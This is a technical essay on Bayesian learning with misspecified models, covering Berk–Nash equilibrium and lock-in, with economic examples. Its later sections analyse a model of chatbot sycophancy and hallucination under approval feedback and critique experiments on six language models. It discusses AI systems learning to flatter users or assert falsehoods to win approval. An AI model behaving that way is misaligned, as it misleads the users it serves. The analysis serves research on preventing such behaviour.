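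Suppose an advertiser's average sales are a base level plus a return on each unit of spending, and both numbers are 1. Spending $x$ costs $x^2/2$, so the best amount to spend is 1. If the advertiser instead believes that the base level is 1.24 and the return is 0.6, it spends 0.6 and expects sales of $1.24 + 0.36 = 1.6$. Actual sales also average $1 + 0.6 = 1.6$, so it sees no reason to change its beliefs.

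The advertiser can learn the return only from variation in its spending. As its beliefs settle, its spending settles too, and the variation disappears before the advertiser has learned the true return. Kaji and colleagues proved that this happens with probability one for almost all true values of the two numbers, if the agent's action changes smoothly with its beliefs and responds to changes in the slope that its current data cannot detect. An advertiser that maximises each period's expected profit meets both conditions, as would an automated system with the same objective. Agents with identical priors can become overconfident or underconfident depending on the outcomes they happen to see.

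So a lasting false belief does not prove that a model class is misspecified. Deliberate experiments distinguish the two cases. If the advertiser kept varying its spending by a fixed amount, it would learn both numbers, but the overconfident worker could vary effort forever without finding the truth, because no rate of return makes $(2+a)\theta$ equal to $1+a$ at every level of effort.

### A monopolist that never settles

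In 1991, the economist Yaw Nyarko described a monopolist that never settles on a price because its model is misspecified. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, the monopolist can charge 2 or 10. On average, it sells 34 units at a price of 2, for a revenue of 68, and 2 units at a price of 10, for a revenue of 20. Its model class gives average sales as $\alpha - \beta \times \text{price}$, with $\alpha$ between 33 and 40 and $\beta$ between 3 and 3.5, a range that excludes the true demand line.

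Neither always charging 2 nor always charging 10 is an equilibrium for the monopolist. If it always charges 2, the only line in its class that predicts 34 sales at that price is $\alpha = 40$, $\beta = 3$. That line also predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, which would earn 100, so the monopolist raises its price. If it always charges 10, the lines that predict 2 sales at that price also predict between 26.8 and 30 sales at a price of 2. Charging 2 would then earn at least 53.6, so the monopolist lowers its price.

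Suppose instead that it charges 10 for a share $s$ of the time. When $s$ is small, the best-fitting line has $\alpha = 40$ and

$$\beta = \frac{3 + 92s}{1 + 24s}.$$

The monopolist is willing to use both prices only if it expects the same revenue from each, which requires $\alpha = 12\beta$ and so $\beta = 10/3$. Solving for $s$ gives the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, $s = 1/36$.

In equilibrium the monopolist expects to sell 33.3 units at the low price and 6.7 at the high one. Both numbers are wrong, even though it keeps trying both prices and has unlimited data on each. But its average revenue is exactly the 66.7 it expects, so a monopolist that checked only its total revenue would never find the problem. The revenue matches because the best-fitting slope is the one that makes the errors in predicted sales, multiplied by the price, average to zero, and these products are the errors in predicted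 revenue.

It also loses only 2% compared with always charging 2. Forced exploration would not help. With an ε-greedy rule at ε = 0.1, it would charge 10 at least 5% of the time and collect enough data at that price to make 2 look better. It would then charge 2 in all the other rounds, but its average revenue would fall to 65.6.

### How the shares move

The monopolist always charges whichever price currently looks best. It does not randomize, so the 1/36 is the share of the time it ends up charging 10. Esponda, Pouzo and Yuichi Yamamoto developed the general method for tracking such shares in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019).

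With enough data, the agent's belief is close to the best fit for the shares of actions it has taken so far. Those shares therefore determine which action looks best, and taking that action changes the shares a little, by less and less as the history gets longer. For the monopolist, the share $s$ of the high price approximately follows

$$\frac{ds}{d\tau} = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } s < 1/36,\\ -s & \text{if } s > 1/36,\end{cases}$$

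where $\tau$ is the logarithm of the number of rounds. Both lines push the share towards 1/36, so it converges there from any starting point. It can take a long time. A monopolist that charged 10 in 50 of its first 100 rounds would, apart from random variation, then charge 2 until round 1,800, when 50 rounds are 1/36 of the total.

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well but make different predictions, the agent may switch actions as its belief shifts among them. The share of time it spends on each action can then settle, even though no single belief justifies all of the actions. Esponda and Pouzo call this a generalized Berk–Nash equilibrium.

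### Which behaviour lasts

If an agent settles on one action, that action must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Once the agent keeps repeating the action, its observations are independent draws from one distribution, like coin tosses. Berk's theorem then applies, and the agent's belief concentrates on the models that best fit the data the action produces. If the action were not optimal under any such belief, the agent would stop taking it. The argument does not show that the agent will settle on an action, and the monopolist never does. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), the stable outcomes of many such learning processes are Berk–Nash equilibria or a subset of them.

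Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, found that some equilibria cannot last. In their example, a seller chooses a whole-number price from 3 to 7, and each customer buys if the price is below what the product is worth to them. These values are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller thinks they are spread evenly over either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half of the customers buy. The 0-to-8 hypothesis predicts 37.5% and the 2-to-10 hypothesis predicts 62.5%, so they fit equally badly. A price of 5 is best for a seller that believes the range is 2 to 10, so it is an equilibrium.

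But the seller's belief swings back and forth, as in the example of the two biased coins. Eventually a run of customers who don't buy convinces it of the low range, and it cuts the price to 4. At 4, three quarters of the customers buy, exactly as the high range predicts, so the seller goes back to believing the high range and charging 5. It never settles there, even though that belief and price form an equilibrium.

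Fudenberg and colleagues proved that an agent can settle only on an action that passes a stricter test. The hypotheses that best fit the action's results may form several groups that make different predictions about the action, and it must be optimal under some belief within each group. This holds even for a patient agent that would give up reward now to learn. Jin made the test stricter still for continuous classes by allowing only the tied hypotheses that a Bayesian learner eventually favours. Sometimes no action passes Jin's test, and the agent keeps changing its behaviour. This can happen even when the class contains the truth, but the prior gives such cases a probability of zero.

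An action is reliably stable if it is the only optimal action under every belief that best fits the data it produces. An agent that starts close enough to those beliefs settles on the action with probability arbitrarily close to one, because taking the action strengthens the beliefs that support it, and those beliefs keep the agent taking it. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that this condition is also necessary for this kind of stability.

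Stable behaviour can still be bad. In another example from the same paper, a seller produces one or two units, and a competitor sees the seller's output and then also produces one or two. The price is 4.5 minus the total output. When the seller produces one unit, two thirds of competitors produce two, and when the seller produces two, only one third do. The seller wrongly believes that competitors choose without seeing its output, so its model has a single probability, $p$, that the competitor produces two units.

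The seller earns 2.33 on average from producing two units and 1.83 from producing one. But a seller that produces one unit comes to believe that $p$ is 2/3 and infers that producing two would earn only 1.67. A seller that produces two comes to believe that $p$ is 1/3 and correctly prefers to keep producing two. Both actions are stable, and from any prior that rules out no value of $p$, the seller has a positive probability of ending up with either. Chance alone can decide which, because a seller that meets many large competitors early will produce one unit and then keep seeing large competitors.

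This is lock-in, where a worse action persists because the data it yields support the belief that favours it. Modest exploration does not break it. If the seller produced two units in a random 5% of rounds, its estimate of $p$ would fall only from 0.667 to 0.65. It prefers two units only when the estimate is below 0.5, so it would have to produce them in more than half of rounds before it preferred to. A seller that estimated a separate probability for each of its own actions would learn the true probabilities from the same 5% of rounds.

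Producing one unit in half of its rounds and two in the other half is also a Berk–Nash equilibrium for this seller, since $p$ would then be 1/2 and both actions would look equally good. But if the share of two-unit rounds rises slightly above half, producing two looks better and the share rises further. The opposite happens if the share falls below half. Random variation makes such departures inevitable, so the seller will not stay at this equilibrium.

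Whether an agent ever reaches a stable action can also depend on its prior. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a central bank that can peg its currency to the dollar or let it float. Pegging is better, and is stable once tried, but a bank that starts out thinking a peg would very probably provoke a speculative attack lets the currency float. Floating provides no evidence about attacks on a peg, so the bank never learns how likely they are. Unlike the seller's problem, this one would disappear if the bank experimented.

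### Very small errors

An agent whose model is only slightly wrong can become certain of something far from the truth, as Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (2023).

In one example, a person is learning whether their ability is 0.2 or 0.4. Their chance of success at a task is effort times ability, plus 0.31 for luck, but they believe luck adds only 0.30. The purpose of their effort is to learn, so they put in less as they become more certain, and none if they are completely certain.

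Suppose the true ability is 0.2. At an effort of 0.5, the person succeeds 41% of the time. Their model predicts 40% if ability is 0.2 and 50% if it is 0.4, so the data favour 0.2. As the person becomes more certain of 0.2, their effort falls. At an effort of 0.02, they succeed 31.4% of the time, while the model predicts 30.4% for an ability of 0.2 and 30.8% for 0.4. The higher ability now fits better, because the small error about luck is larger than the gap between the two predictions.

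A person who is nearly certain that their ability is low, or nearly certain that it is high, makes little effort and therefore sees evidence of high ability. They end up certain that their ability is high, whatever it really is. The same thing happens if the error about luck is a tenth or a thousandth as large, since effort eventually falls low enough for the error to matter. Without any error, the person would learn their true ability. Frick and colleagues extended the result to more than two levels of ability, where the person ends up certain of the highest one.

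The definition of equilibrium cannot settle this case. At complete certainty the person makes no effort, both hypotheses predict 30%, and so certainty in either one is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Frick and colleagues instead looked at what happens near certainty. They compared hypotheses by a condition slightly stronger than a smaller KL divergence: for some small power $q$, and for the actions the agent takes at nearby beliefs,

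$$\sum_y Q(y \mid a)\left(\frac{Q_{\theta'}(y \mid a)}{Q_{\theta}(y \mid a)}\right)^{q} \le 1.$$

When this holds, the odds of $\theta'$ against $\theta$, raised to the power $q$, do not rise on average from one observation to the next. If the condition holds for every rival $\theta'$ at all beliefs near certainty in $\theta$, an agent that starts close enough to that certainty will probably converge to it.

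The extreme outcome depends on effort falling toward zero. Someone whose effort never fell below 0.2 would learn their true ability despite the error about luck, because at that effort the two hypotheses' predictions differ by four percentage points and the error is only one point. Small errors are dangerous mainly for agents that stop gathering informative data as they become confident.

### Rationalizable actions

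Predicting exactly what an agent will end up doing can require a difficult analysis of its learning process. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) offers a simpler calculation that rules out actions without tracking that process. It starts with all the available actions and keeps only those that are optimal under some belief that best fits the data from some mix of the actions still on the list. Removing actions also removes some of the mixes, so more actions may then fail the test. The calculation repeats until no more actions are removed.

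In symbols, each round replaces a set of actions $A$ with

$$\Gamma(A) = \{a : a \text{ is optimal under some belief on } \Theta(\sigma), \text{ for some mix } \sigma \text{ of actions in } A\}.$$

The actions that remain are called Berk–Nash rationalizable. Esponda and Pouzo proved that, with probability one, every action the agent takes infinitely often is among them. Unlike the equilibrium results, this result holds even if the agent's behavior never converges. If only one action remains, the agent is certain to eventually take only that action.

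This happens to the car buyer. No mix of the two prices makes 6,000 look better to it than 2,000, so the higher price drops out in the first round. The buyer will therefore end up offering 2,000, whatever its prior and however lucky its early purchases. Both prices must remain for the monopolist, because it keeps using both forever.

The theorem shows that every action that lasts is rationalizable, but its converse is false. Suppose the seller with the competitor could also produce one and a half units, but would do so only if it believed that $p$ was between 0.48 and 0.52. Suppose also that 90% of competitors would respond to this middle output by producing two units. The middle output is rationalizable, because producing the other two amounts equally often would lead the seller to believe that $p$ was 0.5. But when the seller produces the middle amount, the competitors' responses soon push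 its estimate above 0.52. It then switches to one unit, and the resulting data draw its estimate towards 2/3, so it does not keep producing the middle amount.

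## Worked example: honesty and agreement treated as one trade-off

The chatbot that puts agreement and correction at opposite ends of one scale has only two actions and one number to learn. Xu and colleagues were therefore able to work out its long-run behaviour for every combination of approval rates.

### The model and its best fit

When a user claims something false, the chatbot can agree, which is sycophantic, or correct the user, which is honest. Let $p_S$ be the true probability of approval after a sycophantic reply and $p_H$ the true probability after an honest one. As before, the chatbot models these as $\theta$ and $1-\theta$.

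According to this belief, approval of agreement and disapproval of correction each have probability $\theta$. Learning $\theta$ is therefore like learning the bias of a coin from its tosses. Either of those events counts as heads, which favors agreement, and disapproval of agreement or approval of correction counts as tails, which counts against it. But unlike with an ordinary coin, the chatbot's choice of reply affects how often heads really comes up.

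Let $\pi_S$ be the share of the chatbot's replies that are sycophantic. In the long run, the true share of votes for agreement is

$$m = \pi_S\,p_S + (1-\pi_S)(1-p_H),$$

and the KL divergence of the hypothesis $\theta$ is, apart from a constant,

$$-m\ln\theta - (1-m)\ln(1-\theta).$$

The derivative of this expression is zero at $\theta = m$, so the best-fit hypothesis is

$$\theta^* = \pi_S\,p_S + (1-\pi_S)(1-p_H).$$

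The chatbot expects more approval from agreeing if $\theta^*$ is above one half, and more from correcting if it is below. $\theta^*$ is a weighted average of $p_S$, the value a chatbot learns if it always agrees, and $1-p_H$, the value it learns if it always corrects. The chatbot's long-run behaviour depends on whether each of these two values is above or below one half.

### The four regions

If users approve of most corrections and disapprove of most flattery, both numbers are below one half. Every possible history then leads the chatbot to prefer correction, so honesty is the only rationalizable action. If users instead approve of most flattery and disapprove of most corrections, sycophancy is the only rationalizable action.

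The other two regions are less obvious. When both approval rates are above one half, a chatbot that agrees learns that agreement works, and a chatbot that corrects learns that correction works. Each action is then an equilibrium. The chatbot prefers to agree if the share of its past replies that were sycophantic is above

$$\alpha^* = \frac{p_H - 0.5}{p_S + p_H - 1}.$$

When both approval rates are below one half, the same formula gives the dividing line, but the preferences on either side are reversed. A chatbot that agrees learns that agreement fails and infers that correction must work, while one that corrects infers the opposite.

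| True approval rates | Example ($p_S$, $p_H$) | Chatbot with one scale | Chatbot that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_H > 0.5 > p_S$ | 0.4, 0.8 | Becomes honest | Honest |
| $p_S > 0.5 > p_H$ | 0.7, 0.4 | Becomes sycophantic | Sycophantic |
| Both above 0.5 | 0.6, 0.8 | Can settle on either | Gives the reply users like better |
| Both below 0.5 | 0.3, 0.4 | Keeps switching | Gives the reply users like better |

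Xu and colleagues emphasise how much the single scale shrinks the safe region, where honesty is certain. On a map of all possible pairs of approval rates, this region covers half of the area for a chatbot that has the correct rates and a quarter for the misspecified one. But the region where sycophancy is certain shrinks by just as much. If users approve of flattery 80% of the time and of correction 60% of the time, a chatbot that has the correct rates will always flatter them, whereas the misspecified chatbot may settle on honesty. So the single scale makes the chatbot's behaviour harder to predict, and it makes the chatbot less honest only where users prefer honesty.

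It is therefore important to know which reply users prefer. Xu and colleagues suggest that human feedback often favours agreement, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a slight, uneven preference that varied with the topic and with how open the user was.

### Approval rates of 60% and 80%

Xu and colleagues give general formulas but no worked case, so the figures here are new calculations from their model. Suppose users approve of sycophantic replies with probability $p_S = 0.6$ and honest replies with probability $p_H = 0.8$. They prefer honesty by a wide margin, but they approve of both kinds of reply more than half the time. The chatbot then favors agreeing if the sycophantic share of its past replies is above $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$.

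As in the earlier example with rates of 60% and 70%, a chatbot that always agrees learns $\theta = 0.6$ and predicts that correction will earn approval only 40% of the time. A chatbot that always corrects learns $\theta = 0.2$. It predicts the approval rate for correction exactly and underestimates the rate for agreement, but the underestimate does no harm.

The agent's prior and luck determine which of the two it becomes. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior, always gives the reply it estimates to be best, and breaks ties with a fair coin. Its estimate of $\theta$ is then above one half exactly when it has seen more votes for agreement than against. Its choice therefore depends only on the lead, which is the number of votes for agreement minus the number against. The lead starts at zero and changes by one after every reply.

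When the lead is positive, the chatbot agrees, and the lead grows with probability 0.6 and shrinks with probability 0.4. The lead is then a random walk, and from 1 it returns to zero with probability $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$. With probability 1/3 it never returns, and the chatbot agrees with users forever. When the lead is negative, the chatbot corrects, and the lead moves further from zero with probability 0.8. The probability of a return from $-1$ is then $0.2/0.8 = 1/4$, so with probability 3/4 the chatbot corrects users forever.

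When the lead is zero, the chatbot tosses its coin. The next vote is for agreement with probability 0.6 if it agrees and 0.2 if it corrects, which makes 0.4 on average. Each time the lead is at zero, the chatbot therefore leaves for permanent sycophancy with probability $0.4 \times 1/3 = 2/15$ and for permanent honesty with probability $0.6 \times 3/4 = 9/20$. Otherwise the lead comes back to zero and the process starts again. The probability that it ends in sycophancy is

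$$\frac{2/15}{2/15 + 9/20} = \frac{8}{35} \approx 23\%.$$

So nearly one in four such chatbots would end up flattering users who prefer honesty, and quite soon. After about 100 sycophantic replies, the lead is typically around 20, and the chance that it ever returns to zero is then about 3 in 10,000.

A prior that favours agreement makes lock-in much more likely. Starting the chatbot with a one-vote lead for agreement raises the probability of lock-in from 23% to 49%, and a five-vote lead raises it to 90%. This could matter for language models if most of their sycophancy is already present before preference training begins, as Yang and colleagues found.

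### Why exploration does not free it

Now suppose that the chatbot picks a random reply in a share $\varepsilon$ of its rounds. If it otherwise agrees, half of the random replies are corrections, so $\pi_S = 1 - \varepsilon/2$ and

$$\theta^* = 0.6\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right) + 0.2\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = 0.6 - 0.2\,\varepsilon.$$

This stays above one half for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. Sycophancy can therefore persist unless the chatbot picks its reply at random at least half of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the probability of lock-in falls only from 23% to 20%. Raising $\varepsilon$ above 0.5 rules out lock-in, but random choice alone then makes more than a quarter of the replies sycophantic.

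The chatbot's data clearly contradict its model. In 1,000 rounds with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it corrects about 50 users, and about 40 of them approve, while its best-fit hypothesis predicts 21 approvals. But the chatbot can only respond to the surprising approvals by lowering $\theta$ a little, and the 950 sycophantic replies outweigh them.

A chatbot with a separate estimate for each reply would learn the true approval rates from the same data. After those 1,000 rounds, it would estimate approval at 80% for correction, give or take about 6 points, and 60% for agreement. It would switch to honesty and flatter users only in the 5% of rounds where exploration required it.

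This second chatbot also needs to explore. Xu and colleagues make the correct model class look safer than it is, because they compare their misspecified chatbot, which has to learn, with one that already knows both approval rates. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) proved that a learner that never explores can get stuck on a worse action even when its model class contains the truth. For finite classes, this can happen whenever the class also contains a "decoy", a false hypothesis that predicts the worse action correctly but makes it look like the best one. One decoy for the chatbot with two estimates is the hypothesis that users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 50% of the time. Like the gambler who gave up on the better slot machine, the chatbot can get stuck on agreement after a few corrections that users happen to disapprove of.

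Without exploration, either chatbot can end up flattering users who prefer honesty. A modest amount of exploration corrects this in the chatbot with two estimates but barely helps the one with a single scale.

More sophisticated exploration does not solve the problem in general. Some algorithms explore by choosing the action that could still have the highest reward under their model. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) studies algorithms of this type that assume rewards are a linear function of known features. It proves that if such an algorithm has the best possible guarantees when the assumption holds, then on some problem where the assumption is false, it will lose reward at a constant rate forever.

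### What it takes to make honesty certain

In the example, lowering approval of flattery prevents lock-in to sycophancy much better than rewarding honesty more. If the designers raise approval of correction from 80% to 100%, the probability of lock-in falls from 23% to 12.5%, by the same random-walk calculation. Some risk remains because a chatbot that has settled on agreeing no longer sees how well correction does. If the designers instead lower approval of flattery from 60% to 49%, a chatbot that agrees learns that agreement usually fails, and it becomes honest whatever its prior.

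(At exactly 50%, sycophancy is still rationalizable. But the lead then behaves like a fair random walk whenever it is positive, and always returns to zero, so this chatbot would also end up honest. The rationalizable set can include behaviour that does not last.)

Xu and colleagues call this approach brittle because sycophancy becomes rationalizable again in any new context where $p_H > 0.5 > p_S$ does not hold.

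The condition is a special case of a more general one. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) examines when an agent with a badly wrong model still learns the right action. In one example, two actions have true average rewards of 20 and 18, but the agent assumes that the first reward is always three times the second. No value of its single parameter fits both. If the agent tries only the first action, it infers rewards of 20 and 6.7, and if it tries only the second, it infers 54 and 18. Any mixture of data gives estimates in between, so the agent always prefers the first action, which is correct.

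Banerjee and Gopalan call the set of problems with this property the robust region. They proved that in this region, an ε-greedy agent's average loss per round shrinks over time if its exploration gradually declines, however large the errors in its estimates. The chatbot fits their framework after subtracting 0.5 from both approval rates, and the robust region for honesty is then exactly $p_H > 0.5 > p_S$.

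The result also shows that the size of the misspecification is a poor guide to the danger. If users approve of flattery 45% of the time and of correction 95% of the time, the rates add up to 140%, just as 60% and 80% do, so the chatbot's assumption that they add up to 100% is wrong by the same amount. But with these users the chatbot always becomes honest.

The value of one half has no special significance of its own. It comes from the chatbot's assumption about the total. A chatbot that assumed a total of 1.4 would be exactly right about the users in the worked example, and would compare its estimate of $\theta$ with 0.7. In general, if the chatbot assumes that the two rates add up to $c$, honesty is certain when

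$$p_H > \frac{c}{2} > p_S.$$

To meet this condition, designers would need to know $c$, and it is unclear how they would find it for a neural network.

Xu and colleagues apply their result to each prompt separately, which amounts to giving the chatbot a different $\theta$ for each one. A chatbot that uses the same $\theta$ for many kinds of questions can do worse. Suppose half of its users make factual claims, and approve of agreement 40% of the time and of correction 80% of the time. The other half show it their poems, and approve of praise 90% of the time and of criticism 60% of the time. With the first group alone, the chatbot would certainly become honest. With both groups and one $\theta$, the average approval rates are 65% for agreement or praise and 70% for correction or criticism, and the chatbot can lock in to flattering everyone. It then keeps agreeing with false claims because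 the poets approve of praise, even though most of the users who make those claims dislike being agreed with.

### When users dislike both replies

If both approval rates are below one half, neither action is an equilibrium by itself. Xu and colleagues label this region "No BNE" (BNE stands for Berk–Nash equilibrium) and describe its behaviour as a cycle between the two actions. Their paper defines equilibrium for single actions only. The original definition by Esponda and Pouzo also allows mixtures of actions, and this model always has an equilibrium under that definition, so the label does not mean that the chatbot's behaviour is unpredictable.

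Suppose $p_S = 0.3$ and $p_H = 0.4$. The dividing line is then a sycophantic share of $(-0.1)/(-0.3) = 1/3$. If more than a third of the chatbot's replies have been sycophantic, $\theta^*$ is below one half and the chatbot prefers to correct, which lowers the share. If fewer have been, it prefers to agree, which raises the share. The share therefore settles at one third, as the share of high prices does for the monopolist with the wrong demand curve.

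With the uniform prior and coin-tossing rule from before, the lead now moves back towards zero from both sides. In the long run, the chatbot switches about once in every four replies rather than strictly alternating. Its runs average about three sycophantic replies and six honest ones.

A true two-step cycle occurs in a learner that discards its old data. Suppose developers retrain a chatbot from scratch on the latest batch of ratings. If the last version always agreed, the estimate from its ratings is $\theta = 0.3$, and the new version always corrects the user. The estimate from the new version's ratings is $\theta = 0.6$, so the version after that always agrees. Half of all replies are then sycophantic, rather than a third. A chatbot that uses only its most recent interactions, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments on language models, is between these two cases.

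In the equilibrium with one third sycophantic replies, the chatbot expects approval half of the time whichever kind of reply it gives, but gets it only 37% of the time. The monopolist's total revenue, by contrast, was exactly what it expected. Someone who compared the chatbot's predicted and actual approval rates would see that something was wrong, even without separating the two kinds of reply.

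### Comparing the two replies head to head

The lock-in example requires users to approve of each reply more than half the time. That is possible when each user sees only one reply and rates it thumbs up or thumbs down. But if a rater must choose between the agreeing and correcting replies side by side, the two win rates add up to 1, so the single scale describes them perfectly and the model class contains the truth.

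The trap disappears when users compare the two replies instead of rating single ones. If correction wins more often than agreement, it wins more than half of the time, so the strict condition for honesty is now the same as the ordinary one. The assumption that locks the chatbot in when users rate single replies now makes learning easier. The chatbot does not need to explore, because once it learns that agreement wins 40% of comparisons, it can infer that correction wins 60%. Slivkins and colleagues mention this case, two actions whose average rewards add up to a known number, as one where a purely greedy learner succeeds.

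This limits how much of RLHF the model can explain, since developers collect comparisons more often than ratings of single replies. Lock-in requires absolute ratings, or comparisons with something other than the alternative reply. For instance, if raters compared every reply with the same mediocre reference answer, agreement might win 60% of the time and correction 80%, and lock-in would be possible again. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal that OpenAI used for its GPT-4o update was an absolute rating, so the model fits that update better than it fits standard preference training.

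Xu and colleagues do not discuss comparisons between two replies from the same chatbot, but their model can be extended to them. If both replies agree with the user, one wins and the other loses, which gives one vote for agreement and one against. The same happens if both replies correct the user. Only mixed pairs, with one reply of each kind, affect the balance. Let $w$ be the probability that agreement wins a mixed pair. Then

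$$\theta^* = \frac12 + 2\pi_S(1-\pi_S)\left(w - \frac12\right).$$

If correction wins most mixed pairs, $\theta^*$ is below one half for every mixture of replies. For example, if the chatbot agrees 90% of the time and agreement wins 40% of mixed pairs, then $\theta^* = 0.482$ and the chatbot shifts towards honesty. In this case, it can get stuck only if it never produces a mixed pair, so even a little exploration is enough to prevent that.

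Ties can bring the problem back, depending on how they are recorded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that ties were common in real preference data. Suppose that raters prefer the agreeing reply in 30% of comparisons, prefer the correcting one in 40% and call the rest a tie. If a tie counts as "not preferred" for both replies in the training data, then $p_S = 0.3$ and $p_H = 0.4$, and a third of the chatbot's replies end up sycophantic. If each reply gets half of every tie instead, then $p_S = 0.45$ and $p_H = 0.55$, and the chatbot becomes honest.

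When training on comparisons does produce sycophancy, it can be for the simpler reason that raters sometimes favour agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse reward models trained on comparisons without assuming that anything merges honesty with agreement. If the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, then whether it gives agreement a higher average score depends only on the average log-odds that agreement wins across mixed pairs, not on how often it wins. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine tenths of the mixed pairs and only 1% of the time in the rest. It wins 54% of mixed pairs overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model favours correction.

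They also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that were accurate. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common, and picking from a larger number strengthened the effect. On the other prompts it made sycophancy less common. The accurate replies scored higher on most prompts, so the reward models were not simply rewarding agreement. A reward that favours the wrong reply on some questions is enough to produce these results, even if the learner is not misspecified.

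The two explanations can still work together. The exact result assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to represent any preferences. For a less flexible reward model, Shapira and colleagues could prove that it favours agreement only if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the model's average error on mixed pairs. The language model then trains on a separate score for each reply, and the scores for agreeing and correcting need not add up to a fixed total. A language model that assumed they did could fall into the trap at that stage, even though no rater ever gave an absolute rating.

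### From flattery to hallucination

Xu and colleagues apply the same model to hallucination, which they define as the confident assertion of falsehoods. The two actions are now a fluent but false reply and a truthful reply that may be less fluent or admit uncertainty. A reward model approves of them with probabilities $p_F$ and $p_T$, but the language model represents these as $\theta$ and $1-\theta$. It therefore treats fluency and accuracy as one trade-off, as the chatbot did with agreement and honesty.

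All the earlier results hold with the new labels. The language model is certain to become truthful only if $p_T > 0.5 > p_F$. If the reward model rewards truthful replies 80% of the time and fluent falsehoods 60% of the time, a language model that starts with a uniform prior has the same 8/35 probability of settling on falsehoods.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this adds no new mathematics and present it as a conceptual generalization. It shows that the argument does not depend on flattery. The same trap can arise whenever a learner assumes that two options are opposites and the feedback often rewards both. Their third example, which they call shallow deception, is a choice between a plausible falsehood that is hard to check and admitting "I do not know". (Deception that carries a risk of punishment requires a different model, in which the agent misjudges the risk.) But relabelling the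 actions provides no evidence that language models place fluency and accuracy at opposite ends of one scale.

The assumption is also less natural here than it is for flattery. A reply can easily be both fluent and accurate, whereas it cannot both endorse and correct the same false claim. The two-action model leaves out the fluent and accurate reply, which is usually the best one and may well earn the most approval. The two-action model also assumes that the language model has learned the truth and could state it, but many hallucinations occur because the language model has not learned the answer.

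Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, and that a confident guess is right 20% of the time. A language model with a correct model of the scoring would always guess, because a guess earns 0.2 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. Both approval rates are below one half, so the misspecified language model would guess in 62.5% of cases and admit ignorance in the rest, since it treats every failed guess as evidence for admitting ignorance. Correcting its model of the grader would therefore make it hallucinate more, unless the designers also changed the scoring.

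## Whether language models behave like this agent

Xu and colleagues tested their theory on six language models and found a map of behaviour similar to the predicted one. This similarity is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because a learner that treats agreement and correction separately can produce much the same map.

### The experiment with six models

At each step, a model received a false claim from a user, such as "I think the earth is flat, right?", and chose between two actions, AGREE and CORRECT. It then received a "User Satisfaction Score" of 1 or 0. The chance of a 1 was $p_S$ after AGREE and $p_H$ after CORRECT. The system prompt included instructions to maximise the score and to check the history to see which action actually earned rewards.

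The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and two versions of Qwen, all from 2024 or 2025. Their weights stayed fixed, so they could learn only from the prompt, which listed their last ten choices with the question and score for each. Xu and colleagues treat this list as the agent's belief, citing earlier theoretical work that likens learning from a prompt to Bayesian inference.

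They tested ten levels of each approval rate and ran all 100 combinations ten times each, for 50 steps per run. In the last ten steps of each run, they measured how often the model agreed and how often it switched between the two actions.

When users approved of most corrections and little flattery, the median rate of agreement was close to zero in all six models. When the approval rates were reversed, the models agreed nearly all the time. When both approval rates were high or both were low, agreement varied widely. Switching was most common when both were low.

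Xu and colleagues interpret the wide variation at high rates as lock-in and the switching at low rates as the predicted cycle. They conclude that the experiments rule out the standard theory, in which the agent has a correct model of its environment.

The variation does not show this, because the box plots pool all the combinations of rates in a quadrant. Where both rates are high, agreement earns more in about half of the combinations and correction earns more in the rest, so even an agent that knew both rates would always agree in some combinations and never agree in others. The switching is better evidence against such an agent, but it counts equally against any theory in which the agent has nothing to learn.

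The experiment also did not measure whether the models treat honesty and agreement as the same thing. Xu and colleagues kept the prompt neutral because they assumed that models trained with RLHF already equate user satisfaction with agreement. They did not run the same task with meaningless labels, which would have shown whether the pattern has anything to do with honesty.

### Simpler rules with the same map

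One simple rule is to repeat an action after a reward and switch after a failure. Psychologists call it win-stay, lose-shift. A chatbot that follows it abandons agreement with probability $1-p_S$ at each step and abandons correction with probability $1-p_H$. In the long run, its share of agreement is

$$\frac{1-p_H}{(1-p_S)+(1-p_H)},$$

and it switches in a share

$$\frac{2(1-p_S)(1-p_H)}{(1-p_S)+(1-p_H)}$$

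of its steps. At the centre of each quadrant, this gives the following figures.

| Approval of agreement | Approval of correction | Share of agreement | Steps with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 25% | 38% |
| 75% | 25% | 75% | 38% |
| 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The rule reproduces the high rate of switching when both actions usually fail. It can also look like lock-in, because if users approve of each action 90% of the time, 39% of ten-step measurements would contain only one kind of reply. But the rule predicts 25% agreement at the centre of the honest quadrant, where the six models hardly ever agreed, so they must have used more than the last outcome.

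A learner with a longer memory fits better and does not need to merge anything. Suppose it estimates the approval rate for each action separately, using a uniform prior and the last ten steps, and always takes the action with the higher estimate. If all ten steps were corrections and users approved of $k$ of them, its estimate is $(k+1)/12$ for correction and 1/2 for agreement, since it has no recent data on agreement. It therefore switches to agreement when $k$ is below 5.

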